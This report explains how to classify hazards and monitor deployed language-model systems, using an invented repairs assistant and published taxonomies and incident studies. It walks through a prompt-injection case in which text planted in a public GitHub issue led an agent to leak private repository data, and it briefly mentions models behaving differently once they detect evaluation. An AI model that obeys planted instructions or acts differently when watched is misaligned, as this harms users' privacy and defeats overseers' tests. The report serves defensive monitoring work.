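# Hazard classification and runtime monitoring for deployed AI systems

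## What a deployed AI system consists of and what can go wrong in it

A deployed AI system consists of an AI model in use, the instructions it runs under, the data it draws on, the software it can operate, the settings of all these, and the people who run the system or rely on it. Hazard classification sorts the dangerous states the system can get into. Runtime monitoring measures the system while people use it. Classification guides monitoring because an operator (the organisation that runs the system) needs a list of hazards before it can decide what to measure.

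The systems discussed here mostly use large language models, which take in text and produce text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes among the parts of such a system the models, prompts, safety policies, components that look up documents, memory stores, interfaces to outside tools, monitoring and human operators. The survey is about attacks, but the list applies equally well to ordinary faults. Any part other than the model can change or fail while the model stays the same.

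### One request, from the user to the reader

In an invented example, a housing association runs an assistant that tenants use to report repairs. On a Saturday evening, a tenant writes that the boiler has gone out and there is an odd smell in the kitchen.

That message is the user input. Before the model receives it, software joins it to text that the tenant never sees. The system prompt comes first. It contains the operator's standing instructions, in this case how to rank repairs and when to send a tenant to the emergency line. In a step called retrieval, a search component then adds the passages from the association's documents that best match the message, here two paragraphs of the repairs handbook. Memory adds notes from earlier conversations, such as the tenant's complaint about the same boiler in March. All this text together is called the context, and it is the only information the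 model has about the case.

The model can respond with a reply to the tenant or with a tool call, which is a request for software outside the model to do something. To request an engineer, the model writes the name of the booking tool and the values to fill in (address, type of fault, priority), and the booking software makes the booking. Guardrails are checks outside the model, at several points in this process, that flag or block an input, an output or an action. One might scan the tenant's message for abuse, and another might stop a fourth booking for the same flat in a day. A model's trained habit of refusing some requests is not a guardrail in this sense, because it is inside the model.

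The booking software returns a result, the result goes into the context, and the model writes its reply. Many systems also let the model choose the next step based on the result, such as checking the engineers' calendar, texting the caretaker or ordering a part. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools. The path ends with the tenant, who reads the reply and acts on it, and a dispatcher at the association, who sees the booking in a queue.

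A failure can start anywhere along the way. Five levels are enough to say where.

| Level | What belongs to it | An invented failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model and the behaviour it learned in training | The handbook's rule on gas is in the context, but the model takes the smell for a blocked drain and asks for a routine visit. |
| Instructions and context | System prompt, retrieved documents, memory, user input | Last week somebody shortened the system prompt and cut the line about smells near boilers. |
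| Tools and integrations | The software that the model calls, and the connections to it | The supplier has reversed the priority scale. The model sends 1 for "most urgent" and the software files it as least urgent. |
| Settings and infrastructure | Model version, limits, permissions, addresses, servers | After maintenance on Friday the booking tool still points to a test database, so no engineer ever sees the visit. |
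| People and organisation | Operators, reviewers, users, their duties and habits | The booking arrives correctly marked as urgent, but nobody has the job of reading the queue at weekends. |

The third row is more typical than it may look. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) surveys systems that combine models with other components. It lists mismatched interfaces, inconsistent data formats, weak error handling and brittle tool chains as sources of failure in real applications, and adds that many of the tools were never designed for use with a language model.

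A failure belongs to the level where it arises, which is often not where it shows. When the system prompt lost its line on smells, someone reading the conversation would have seen only a model that gave bad advice. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) opens with a similar case, in a system that answers questions from documents it looks up in an index, a numerical catalogue of passages. A rebuild of the index changes how the software scales the numbers, and 40% of the passages that the search returns are then irrelevant. The model keeps writing fluent answers from the wrong material, and answer quality falls from 0.82 to 0.59 on a scale that ends at 1. Nobody notices for eleven days, because the search still returns documents, the model still produces text, and every health check passes. The case belongs to settings and infrastructure, where the failure arose, although one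 could also see it as a failure of instructions and context, since the model received the wrong passages. The paper is short and draws its company cases from a small number of organisations, so it is better evidence that such failures occur than of how often they do.

### Hazard, harm, incident and cause

Harm is damage to somebody or something. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* distinguishes harms by kind (physical, psychological, economic), by severity, by how many people they reach and by whether they are reversible. A hazard precedes harm. The *STPA Handbook*, a safety engineering manual by Leveson and Thomas (2018), defines it as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. In the housing case, the hazard is that a report of a possible gas leak gets no emergency response. Whether anyone is harmed then depends on things the association does not control,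 such as whether the smell is gas and whether the tenant opens a window. Leveson and Thomas limit hazards to what a system's designers can control. In their example, the engineers of a nuclear plant can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind, so the hazard is the release.

An incident is an event in which a hazard leads to harm or nearly does. If the tenant passes out, that is an incident. If the caretaker happens to walk by, notices the gas and shuts it off, that is a near miss, which also counts as an incident. If the smell came from a burnt pan, there was no incident, but the hazard is still there for the next tenant.

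Different bodies of work define these words differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, come closest to the usage here. They define hazards as conditions of a system and incidents as events that caused harm or could have. They also observe that, as of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an "AI incident". The OECD definitions, reproduced in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), count an event as an incident only if it results in actual harm, which can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or legal duties, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident is a hazard. The caretaker's near miss is therefore an incident for Wei and Heim and a hazard for the OECD,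 so anyone who compares counts from two databases has to check which definition each one uses.

The shortened prompt, the reversed scale and the unread queue are causes rather than hazards. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing a cause such as "brake failure" as a hazard, because the analyst then overlooks other causes of the same hazardous state. The table gives five causes of one such state, and a better model would remove only the first.

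A single fault can also do several kinds of harm. If the priority scale is reversed, a gas leak waits two weeks and an engineer is sent out at midnight for a dripping tap. The needless visit costs the association some money, but it does more harm if that engineer was the only one on duty and another tenant had no heating. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give an example from security, where the same line of text is harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. They also show that one kind of harm can come from several faults, since private data can leak from the model's weights, the context, document stores, logs, memories or tool output. Each of these needs its own remedy. For example, training a model not to memorise personal details doesn't stop a search component from opening files to the wrong user.

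A record of a failure therefore needs at least two entries, one for the hazard or harm and one for the level. A search for a broken part may also find nothing. With the reversed scale, the booking software works as its supplier intends and the model follows its instructions. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although those in the real aircraft did not. The simulator left out the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft stops, and pilots who did not feel it pressed longer and harder. Giving pilots the missing feedback was a better solution than strengthening the pedals, which would have treated the symptom.

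### What a test before release leaves open

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as AI 800-4 in March 2026, defines "post-deployment monitoring" very broadly. Post-deployment is the period after a system goes into at least partial working operation, so a pilot with twenty tenants counts. Monitoring is any type of measurement, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data gathering. The definition covers the system and the components that interact with it directly, but not wider matters such as how many firms adopt AI. The report divides monitoring into six kinds, which range from checking whether the system still works as intended to measuring its large-scale effects on people.

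Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao and colleagues give three reasons for monitoring: to confirm that the system works reliably in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs, and to find unexpected consequences of using the system in new or changing contexts. They consider tests before release valuable but argue that such tests cannot serve these three purposes.

Part of the reason is chance, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input, so a test only samples its behaviour. Suppose the repairs assistant mishandles one request in 2,000. A test of 500 requests then has a probability of (1 − 1/2,000)^500, or about 78%, of showing no failure, while a service that handles 1,000 requests a day will mishandle one every two days on average. This calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, which people may write late at night, in any of three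 languages, or about two problems at once. Rao and colleagues add that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, and may therefore behave differently in use.

A test of the model tests only one component of the system. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how safety results change when a model runs inside a scaffold, a program that organises its work into steps or divides it among several calls. The study tested six models on bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), both directly and through three scaffolds. Over 60,112 scored evaluations, two of the scaffolds left average measured safety within 2 percentage points of the direct result. The third, which cuts a task into pieces and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Some individual models changed much more than the average. On the same sycophancy questions,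 the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

When the third scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the model was in effect answering a different question. Some of the 7.3 points may therefore reflect the measurement more than any change in the models' behavior. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Gringras worked alone and built his test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and he asks for an independent replication. His results don't support a general claim that scaffolds make models less safe, but they are good evidence for his practical conclusion that each configuration needs its own test, since nobody could have predicted from the direct scores which model would lose and which would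 gain.

Testing the whole configuration is therefore better, but the result holds only until the configuration changes, which happens without notice when an index is rebuilt or a supplier introduces a new scale. Participants in the NIST workshops described the difficulty of keeping up with vendors who add features to products already in service. Some effects appear only after release. For example, tests of the assistant will not show whether dispatchers stop reading tenants' own words because its summary is quicker.

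### Testing, monitoring, blocking and responding

People who discuss the safety of deployed AI systems often conflate testing, monitoring, blocking and responding, which are four separate tasks. Testing runs a system on chosen inputs to help people decide whether to release or change it. Monitoring measures the system on the inputs users actually send, and by itself changes nothing. Blocking stops a single message or action as it occurs, using only the information available at that moment. Responding is what people do once they know of a failure, such as returning to an earlier version, switching off a tool, warning the tenants or looking for the cause.

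Tests, monitors and guardrails are easy to confuse because the same software can serve as all three. A classifier that scores messages for danger is a test instrument when an engineer runs it on saved cases, a monitor when it records scores on live traffic, and a guardrail when a high score holds the message back. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. In *Second Key Update*, an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) class checks on inputs, outputs and a model's intermediate reasoning as deployment safeguards. They use "post-deployment monitoring" mainly for tools that trace where models and AI-generated content came from and where they went. All of this is monitoring in NIST's sense. Bengio and colleagues also list what can follow a detection, and only some of these responses stop anything: a log entry, a filter, a flag, an automatic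 failsafe, or a human taking over.

An operator can do one of the four tasks well and neglect the next. One participant at the NIST workshops found it unclear what the plan is once monitoring detects an anomaly. In the housing case, a monitor could flag the misfiled gas report within a minute, but on a Saturday evening the flag would help only if somebody was there to read it and had the authority to send an engineer.

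The following sections follow the order of an operator's work. The operator first chooses among the published hazard classifications and uses incident records to rank the hazards. It then analyses its own deployment for dangers that no general list contains, decides what to record and which signal would reveal each hazard, and sets up runtime checks on content and actions. It must also search separately for failures that raise no alarm. When something goes wrong, the operator contains the problem and restores service before looking for the cause and reporting the incident. If the cause was not on anyone's list, the operator returns to the analysis. The last section assesses how much of this practice rests on good evidence.

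## Choosing a hazard classification

An operator who wants a ready-made list of hazards has many to choose from. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* presents a database of more than 1,700 risks drawn from 74 existing classifications. Many of these classifications sort different things: harmful outputs, causes, security weaknesses, places in the application, or properties of the AI and its surroundings. Classifying the same case under each one is the easiest way to see the differences.

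### The GitHub case

GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in public or private folders called repositories. Anyone can report a problem in a public repository by posting a note called an issue. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), the security company Invariant Labs showed how an issue could make a programmer's own agent publish private data.

The agent was Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus. It reached GitHub through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The researchers set up an account with a public repository and several private ones, and posted an issue in the public one that contained instructions for any agent that read it. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, fetched information from the private repositories and put it into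 a proposed change to the public one, where anybody could see it. The leaked details included the name of a private project and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose to allow all calls and stop watching.

The server worked as designed, and nobody had tampered with a tool. The agent could open the private repositories because it used the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out. Willison (2025), in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, traces the danger to three conditions together: the agent had access to private data, it read text that could contain malicious instructions, and it had a way to send data out. The researchers only demonstrated the attack on test repositories, but the hazard exists wherever an agent meets all three conditions.

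### Sorting by harm and by cause

AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots from the non-profit association MLCommons, has the best-developed list of harmful outputs. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve categories: violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, other sex-related crimes, nonviolent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice (on elections, money, health or law). It groups these into physical hazards, nonphysical hazards, and contextual hazards, which depend on the situation.

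The MLCommons benchmark sends a system single text prompts meant to draw out a bad response, and a group of specially trained models rates whether each response violates the standard. MLCommons has over 24,000 prompts per language and keeps half of them private. A system earns the grade "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system, and "Excellent" only if fewer than 0.1% of its responses violate the standard. The benchmark covers only what MLCommons calls content hazards, which arise directly from the text of one response. It leaves out bias, for example, because bias shows up only over a longer exchange.

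The GitHub case would be classified under privacy, but a good privacy grade would be weak evidence that a system could avoid this failure. The user's request was harmless, and the account owner was entitled to see everything the agent fetched. The damage came from where the agent put that information. An operator monitoring for privacy might scan the agent's replies for personal data. That scan would flag replies to the owner's ordinary questions about private projects but miss the leak, which happened through a tool call.

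The choice of harm can also be unclear. In October 2025 the OECD's incident monitor recorded a similar attack on GitHub's own coding assistant. The entry, *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), lists the harm as damage to property and a violation of intellectual property rights. A reviewer using the AILuminate list could correctly classify the same leak under either intellectual property or privacy.

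The MIT repository has a separate classification for causes, with three fields. Entity is AI, human or other. Intent is intentional, unintentional or other. Timing is before deployment, after deployment or other. That makes 27 possible combinations, and at least four of them fit the GitHub case:

| Whose part the reviewer considers | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker who planted the text | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
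| The agent that copied the data | AI | Unintentional | After deployment |
| The user who allowed every call | Human | Unintentional | After deployment |
| A developer who designed the agent with access to everything | Human | Unintentional | Before deployment |

These fields help researchers compare large collections of risks, but they are less useful to an operator because they don't show which tool, text or permission was involved. The timing field is also of little use for runtime monitoring, since nearly everything a monitor can catch happens after deployment.

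The same repository sorts risks by subject into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental risks; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The GitHub case fits two privacy and security subdomains equally well, because the harm was a leak of sensitive information and the weakness that allowed it was a security vulnerability. Many other subdomains, such as the concentration of power or competition between AI developers, cover risks that a single operator could not monitor.

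### Lists of security weaknesses

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes two lists of ten security risks, one for applications built on language models and one for agents. It released the current edition of the application list in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the agent list in December 2025. The application list below follows the order in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

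| No. | Applications (2026) | Agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (no limit on use or cost) | Memory and context poisoning |
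| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure communication between agents |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (in the index used for retrieval) | Human-agent trust exploitation (persuasive explanations win approval for harmful actions) |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

The top three categories on the application list all fit the GitHub case. The attack worked through prompt injection, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains as an input changing the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The resulting harm was sensitive information disclosure. Excessive agency, which comes from too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy, made the attack possible. An operator who picks only one category leaves out the other two parts of this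 description.

The classification also affects what the operator does next. An operator who classifies the case as prompt injection will probably look for software that recognises hostile text. Invariant Labs reports that many ready-made detectors missed this attack, although it sells a competing product and gives no figures. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises assuming that planted instructions will eventually get through, and limiting what the model may do and where its outputs may go. That advice points to the excessive agency category, and so to the model's permissions, which an operator can list and check before any attack.

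On the agent list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues file the GitHub case under supply chain vulnerabilities, which they describe as the poisoning of components that an agent uses while it runs. The choice is defensible because the planted text arrived through an outside service. But an operator who followed the label would check where the components came from and whether anyone had altered them, and every component would pass. Agent goal hijack fits better. They describe it as hidden prompts that turn assistants into silent channels for stolen data, though their example is a different attack, EchoLeak. Tool misuse also fits, since the agent used legitimate tools to do damage.

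A category's rank on the application list mostly reflects a vote of practitioners, not how often the category occurs. For the 2026 edition the project compared the vote with incident records for the first time, but the vote still made up three-quarters of the result, according to ReversingLabs, a security company that quotes the project's co-chair Steve Wilson. Incident counts alone would have left prompt injection out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams work hard against injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the counts would look the same if practitioners overrated the risk.

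### Sorting by place in the system

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) sorts fifteen failure modes by whether they arise inside the model, in its input, or in the software that acts on its output.

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Hallucinations (fluent but false statements) and factual errors; self-contradiction; collapse or looping of multi-step plans; overconfidence; failure to follow the constraints of the task |
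| Input and context | Ambiguous or incomplete prompts; prompt injection; loss of earlier context; inputs from an unfamiliar domain; conflicting instructions |
| System and operations | Wrong tool calls; failure of an outside tool; communication breakdown between agents; conflict with business rules; loss of accuracy through cost-cutting |

The groups roughly match the five levels in the previous section. Reasoning corresponds to the model, and input and context correspond to the second level. The last group covers both tools and settings. No group covers people and organisation, so the housing association's unread weekend queue would not fit anywhere.

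The GitHub case fits prompt injection, in the input and context group, which is the right place to start looking. Vinay says the weakness is so common because many systems simply join untrusted text to the prompt. But the category doesn't cover the agent's permissions, and none of the five system failures clearly does either, because the tool calls were valid and the tools did what the agent requested. "Conflict with business rules" would apply only if the operator had already written a rule against moving private data into public places.

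*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed scheme for prompts, dividing the ways they can fail into six categories with 27 subtypes.

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Specification and intent | Ambiguous instruction; missing constraints; conflicting instructions; mismatch with what the user wants |
| Input and content | False information; malicious prompt injection; toxic or forbidden input; text and images that disagree |
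| Structure and formatting | No separation of roles; poor organisation; syntax errors; no output format; too many tasks at once |
| Context and memory | Overflow; missing context; irrelevant context; unclear references; forgotten instructions |
| Performance and efficiency | Excessive length; wasteful examples; no reuse of repeated text; unlimited output |
| Maintainability and engineering | Copies of a prompt scattered through the code; too little testing; poor documentation; gaps in security review; mismatch with the software that reads the output |

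Tian and colleagues drew these from research papers and suppliers' guidelines. They aimed for categories that do not overlap, but the GitHub case fits three subtypes in three categories. Someone injected instructions, the agent did not separate a stranger's text from its user's request, and a security review should have found the attack route. Each subtype comes with remedies, such as marking outside text so that the model does not treat it as an instruction, which makes the scheme useful to whoever maintains the prompts. The remedies for these three subtypes do not include narrowing the agent's access, which would have prevented the leak even if the model had obeyed the planted text.

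PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* covers access more directly, by sorting the properties of an AI system and its surroundings. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), an engineering method that traces chains of events leading to harm and estimates how likely they are. The taxonomy has four main categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as reason or use tools. Domain knowledge is expertise that could enable harm, for example in biology or computer security. Affordances are what the surroundings allow the system to do, and include access control, tool accessibility, access to resources, and speed and scale. Impact domains are who or what is harmed, whether individuals, society or the biosphere.

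An assessor traces paths from the system's properties to possible harms, and from harms back to the properties that enable them. For the GitHub agent, one path runs from tool use (a capability) through tool accessibility and access control (affordances) to a person's privacy and security (an impact). Anyone who traced that path before release would have asked why an agent that reads public notes can also open private repositories. The path does not show how an attacker would exploit that access, though. The project has so far published the top three of the taxonomy's five levels of detail. Individual hazards belong at the bottom, so for now each operator has to supply its own.

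### Recording harm, level and mechanism

For the GitHub agent, the most useful of these categories are excessive agency and access control, because they direct the operator to permissions it can check immediately. To catch a leak during a run, the operator also needs to know how the failure happens. The agent reads a public issue, opens a private repository and writes to a public place. The tool calls show this sequence even if nobody recognises the planted text as hostile.

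Invariant Labs proposes a rule that raises a violation if a repository call names a different repository or owner from an earlier call in the same session. The rule doesn't require any judgement about the text, but it also blocks legitimate work that involves two repositories.

A hazard record should therefore have at least three fields: the harm, the level and the mechanism. The table shows these fields for the GitHub agent and two of the invented failures at the housing association.

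| Hazard | Harm | Level | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can be led to publish private data | Loss of privacy | Instructions and context | The agent obeys instructions that a stranger planted in a public issue |
| A report of a possible gas leak gets no emergency response | Injury | Instructions and context | An edit to the system prompt removed the line about smells near boilers |
| A report of a possible gas leak gets no emergency response | Injury | Settings and infrastructure | The booking tool still points to a test database |

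Classifying by level separates the two gas entries. Classifying by mechanism as well shows that the two entries under instructions and context need different monitoring. Comparing prompt versions would reveal the missing line about smells, but it would show nothing unusual about the GitHub agent, because its standing instructions never changed.

The published schemes can supply the values for these fields. For harm, an operator can use the AILuminate categories, the MIT domains or the ten categories of RealHarm, a collection of real failures. For mechanism, Tian and colleagues' subtypes suit a chatbot that only answers questions, while the OWASP agent list is a better starting point for a system that acts through tools. For level, the five values from the previous section are enough.

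Some operators will want more fields, such as how an error escaped notice or which indicator goes with each class of failure. Every added field gives reviewers another chance to disagree. If two reviewers agree on each field 90% of the time, independently of the other fields, they will agree on all three fields for about 73% of hazards (0.9³) and on all fields for about 59% if there are five. The real drop in agreement may be smaller, because a confusing case tends to confuse people in every field. Finer categories also make disagreement more likely, since reviewers who both blame the prompt may still choose different subtypes out of 27.

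No published figures show how large this problem is for the schemes that sort by place. Vinay reports no test in which people sorted the same failures independently. Tian and colleagues held several rounds of workshops to make their categories consistent, but they did not measure the result. Having a language model do the sorting doesn't guarantee consistency. Vinay cites a study in which models compared pairs of answers, and about 48% of their verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places. That figure doesn't apply directly to sorting hazards, which is a different task, but it is a good reason to check a model's choices against a person's.

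An operator can measure agreement on its own records. Two people fill in the fields for the same hazards without conferring, and then compare them field by field. The plain percentage of matches is too flattering when one value is very common, because the reviewers will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose each reviewer assigns 60% of hazards to the "instructions and context" level and 10% to each of the other four levels. The share of matches expected by chance is then 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40. If the reviewers match on 80 hazards out of 100, kappa is (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

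When a field scores badly, a written rule may help more than new categories. In the GitHub case, one reviewer might choose "instructions and context" because of the planted text, and another might choose "settings and infrastructure" because of the broad permissions. A workable rule is to record the level at which the run first departed from what the operator intended. The agent accepted a stranger's instructions before it misused its access, so the level is "instructions and context". Reviewers can note the permissions separately, and the remedy can still start with them.

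### How the choice goes wrong

Overlapping categories distort the counts that an operator uses to set priorities. Vinay lists conflicting instructions under input and context, and failure to follow a task's constraints under reasoning, but says that the first often triggers the second. Suppose the repairs assistant is told to keep replies under fifty words and to include full safety advice, and it leaves out the advice. Reviewers could choose either category, and if half choose each, neither count may look large enough to act on.

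A more serious mistake is to read a list of harms as a list of causes. Misinformation is on the OWASP application list, and Infosecurity Magazine includes hallucinations, ambiguous prompts and biased data among the causes of misinformation. An operator who responds to every case by buying a better model may reduce the hallucinations, but the ambiguous prompts will remain. The rebuilt search index in Paul and Nandy's example could also lead reviewers to choose "hallucination" and blame the model. Vinay warns, without giving figures, that teams often mistake unclear prompts and failing tools for bad reasoning. The level in a new record is therefore a guess until somebody has looked at the trace, so reviewers need to be able to enter "not yet known" and correct it later.

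That value should be separate from "other". In the MIT scheme, "other" under entity covers both causes that are neither human nor AI and causes that are ambiguous. Operators need to handle these differently, because an ambiguous case needs more information, while a clear case that fits nowhere needs a new category. About 14% of the incident records that OWASP's project collected (1,075 of 7,714) lacked enough detail to be sorted. A growing "other" category can show that the list is missing a category. Vinay's abstract mentions version drift, in which a supplier updates a model and a stable application starts to behave differently, but none of the fifteen failure modes covers it. Reviewers using that list would have to put such cases in a category that doesn't fit or leave them unsorted.

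A classification can also become outdated when the system gains new abilities. If the repairs assistant at first only answered questions, a list of harmful outputs would have covered much of what could go wrong. Once it can book engineers, its worst failures may come with a polite and accurate reply, and the old categories don't cover a booking that went to the wrong database. OWASP's lists show how quickly this can happen. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the application list, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues created the agent list because they thought a single category was no longer enough.

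Tian and colleagues recommend versioning a taxonomy and tying it to the conditions in which people observed the failures, including the model and its settings. An operator can note the taxonomy version in every hazard record and review the categories whenever the system gets a new tool or permission. If the categories change, the operator may need to reclassify old records. Otherwise, a later rise in a hazard count may reflect only the new categories.

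## Ranking hazards by what incident records show

An operator needs more than a list of hazards to decide which one to deal with first. The obvious evidence is the record of past incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,505 incidents and the AIAAIC repository, which also covers controversies over algorithms and automation, held 2,249. Researchers have sorted and counted the cases in these and other collections, but their rankings differ greatly. An operator could cite one study to justify buying a better model, another for checking its software packages, and a third for doing neither. Most of the disagreement comes from how each group collected its cases.

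### Failures that became public

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AIID, social media and major news websites, and kept 68. Each case had to involve an application that takes in and produces text, and a failure that could harm the organisation running it. All or much of the conversation also had to have been published. The researchers derived ten hazard categories from these cases, and one conversation can belong to several.

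| Category | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Misinformation and fabrication | Presents something false or misleading as fact |
| Interaction disconnect | Loses the thread or misses what the user wants |
| Operational disruption | Breaks its instructions because a user manipulated it, for example by promising free products |
| Brand-damaging conduct | Criticises or embarrasses the company it represents |
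| Unsettling interaction | Becomes aggressive, overemotional or too personal |
| Criminal conduct | Encourages or helps with illegal acts |
| Violence and toxicity | Endorses violence or uses abusive language |
| Bias and discrimination | Shows prejudice against a person or group |
| Privacy violation | Discloses personal or sensitive information |
| Vulnerable individual misguidance | Overlooks signs that the user is in danger, or makes the danger worse |

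Misinformation accounts for more than a third of the cases. Interaction disconnect and operational disruption follow with about 10% each, but operational disruption more often caused the company medium or serious damage. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to technical faults. The operator changed nothing afterwards in 69% of cases, patched the system in 19%, and shut it down in 12% (about eight cases). The researchers take the shutdowns as a sign that operators had no plan for incidents, although shutting down may have been the right plan for some of these systems.

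Because the collection includes only incidents with a published conversation, it favours failures that are visible in the text. When the housing association's booking software reads the priority scale backwards, the conversation shows a polite assistant confirming an urgent visit, and nobody would post that online. The requirement also makes the model look responsible for faults that arise elsewhere. If an edit to the system prompt removed the line about smells near boilers, a reader of the conversation would see only a model giving dangerous advice. The 76% is therefore better evidence of where failures become visible than of where they arise. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using the collection for statistics, and with so few cases even a random sample would only narrow the share of technical faults to between about 4% and 18%. The conversations are more useful as test material, and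 the researchers used them to test guardrails.

The ranking changes completely when incidents don't have to involve a conversation. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined the 499 incidents in the AIID and AIAAIC databases in which a generative AI system was at fault. Two people coded each incident for who was harmed, the type of harm and every contributing failure.

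| Where the failure arose | Times coded | Most frequent example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection and use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6) |

Much of the malicious use involved deepfakes made for fraud, impersonation, political deception or pornography. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. Harm to users most often came from hallucination.

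Most of this malicious use doesn't concern an operator whose users report broken boilers, but the finding about who is harmed does, because a gas leak also endangers the neighbours upstairs, who never wrote to the assistant and can't correct its mistake. Li and colleagues also found that some harms require two failures. When a lawyer presents invented cases to a court, the model made them up and the lawyer didn't check them, so a record that lists only one cause would omit the other.

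Some AI systems cause harm without malfunctioning. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes six ways AI leads to harm. Three are intentional: harmful design, misuse and attacks. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a working system does damage because of the setting it operates in. For example, Chicago's police installed a system that detects gunfire by sound. It sent officers out about 70 times a day, and they then took longer to reach people who had called the emergency line.

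Her main example of failed oversight is an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom. The testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat the test for somebody else, and two staff members had to agree before a result counted as invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. The staff still declared more than half of these tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. A reviewer checking one recording at a time could easily miss the problem, which was clear from the overall share of flagged recordings. The housing association has a similar weakness if its dispatchers approve whatever priority the assistant suggests.

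Hoffmann checked her scheme by classifying a random sample of 200 incidents from the AIID. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. The AIID depends on journalists, so she expects it to contain too many striking cases, such as a fake video of a politician, and too few cases of integration harm, such as a police force that answers calls more slowly.

### Failures that developers reported

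Security advisories are public notices of weaknesses in software packages. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models or related software. Two researchers classified a random 100 of them using OWASP's 2025 list for applications, giving each advisory every label that applied. Their agreement before discussion was 0.76 (kappa), so trained people can apply the list fairly consistently.

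Supply chain had the most advisories (44), followed by excessive agency (20), prompt injection (18), sensitive information disclosure (17), unbounded consumption (17) and improper output handling (12). None fell under misinformation. This ranking partly reflects the source, because a flaw in a software package is almost by definition a supply chain problem for anyone who installs it, and people don't publish security advisories about a chatbot's wrong answers.

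The combinations of labels are more informative than their ranking. Of the 100 advisories, 37 had more than one label. Supply chain and excessive agency occurred together most often, in 12 advisories, but both labels are common, and about 9 advisories would have had both by chance (44 × 20 / 100). Prompt injection and improper output handling occurred together in 10 advisories, compared with about 2 expected by chance. Prompt injection and excessive agency also occurred together in 10, compared with about 4 expected by chance.

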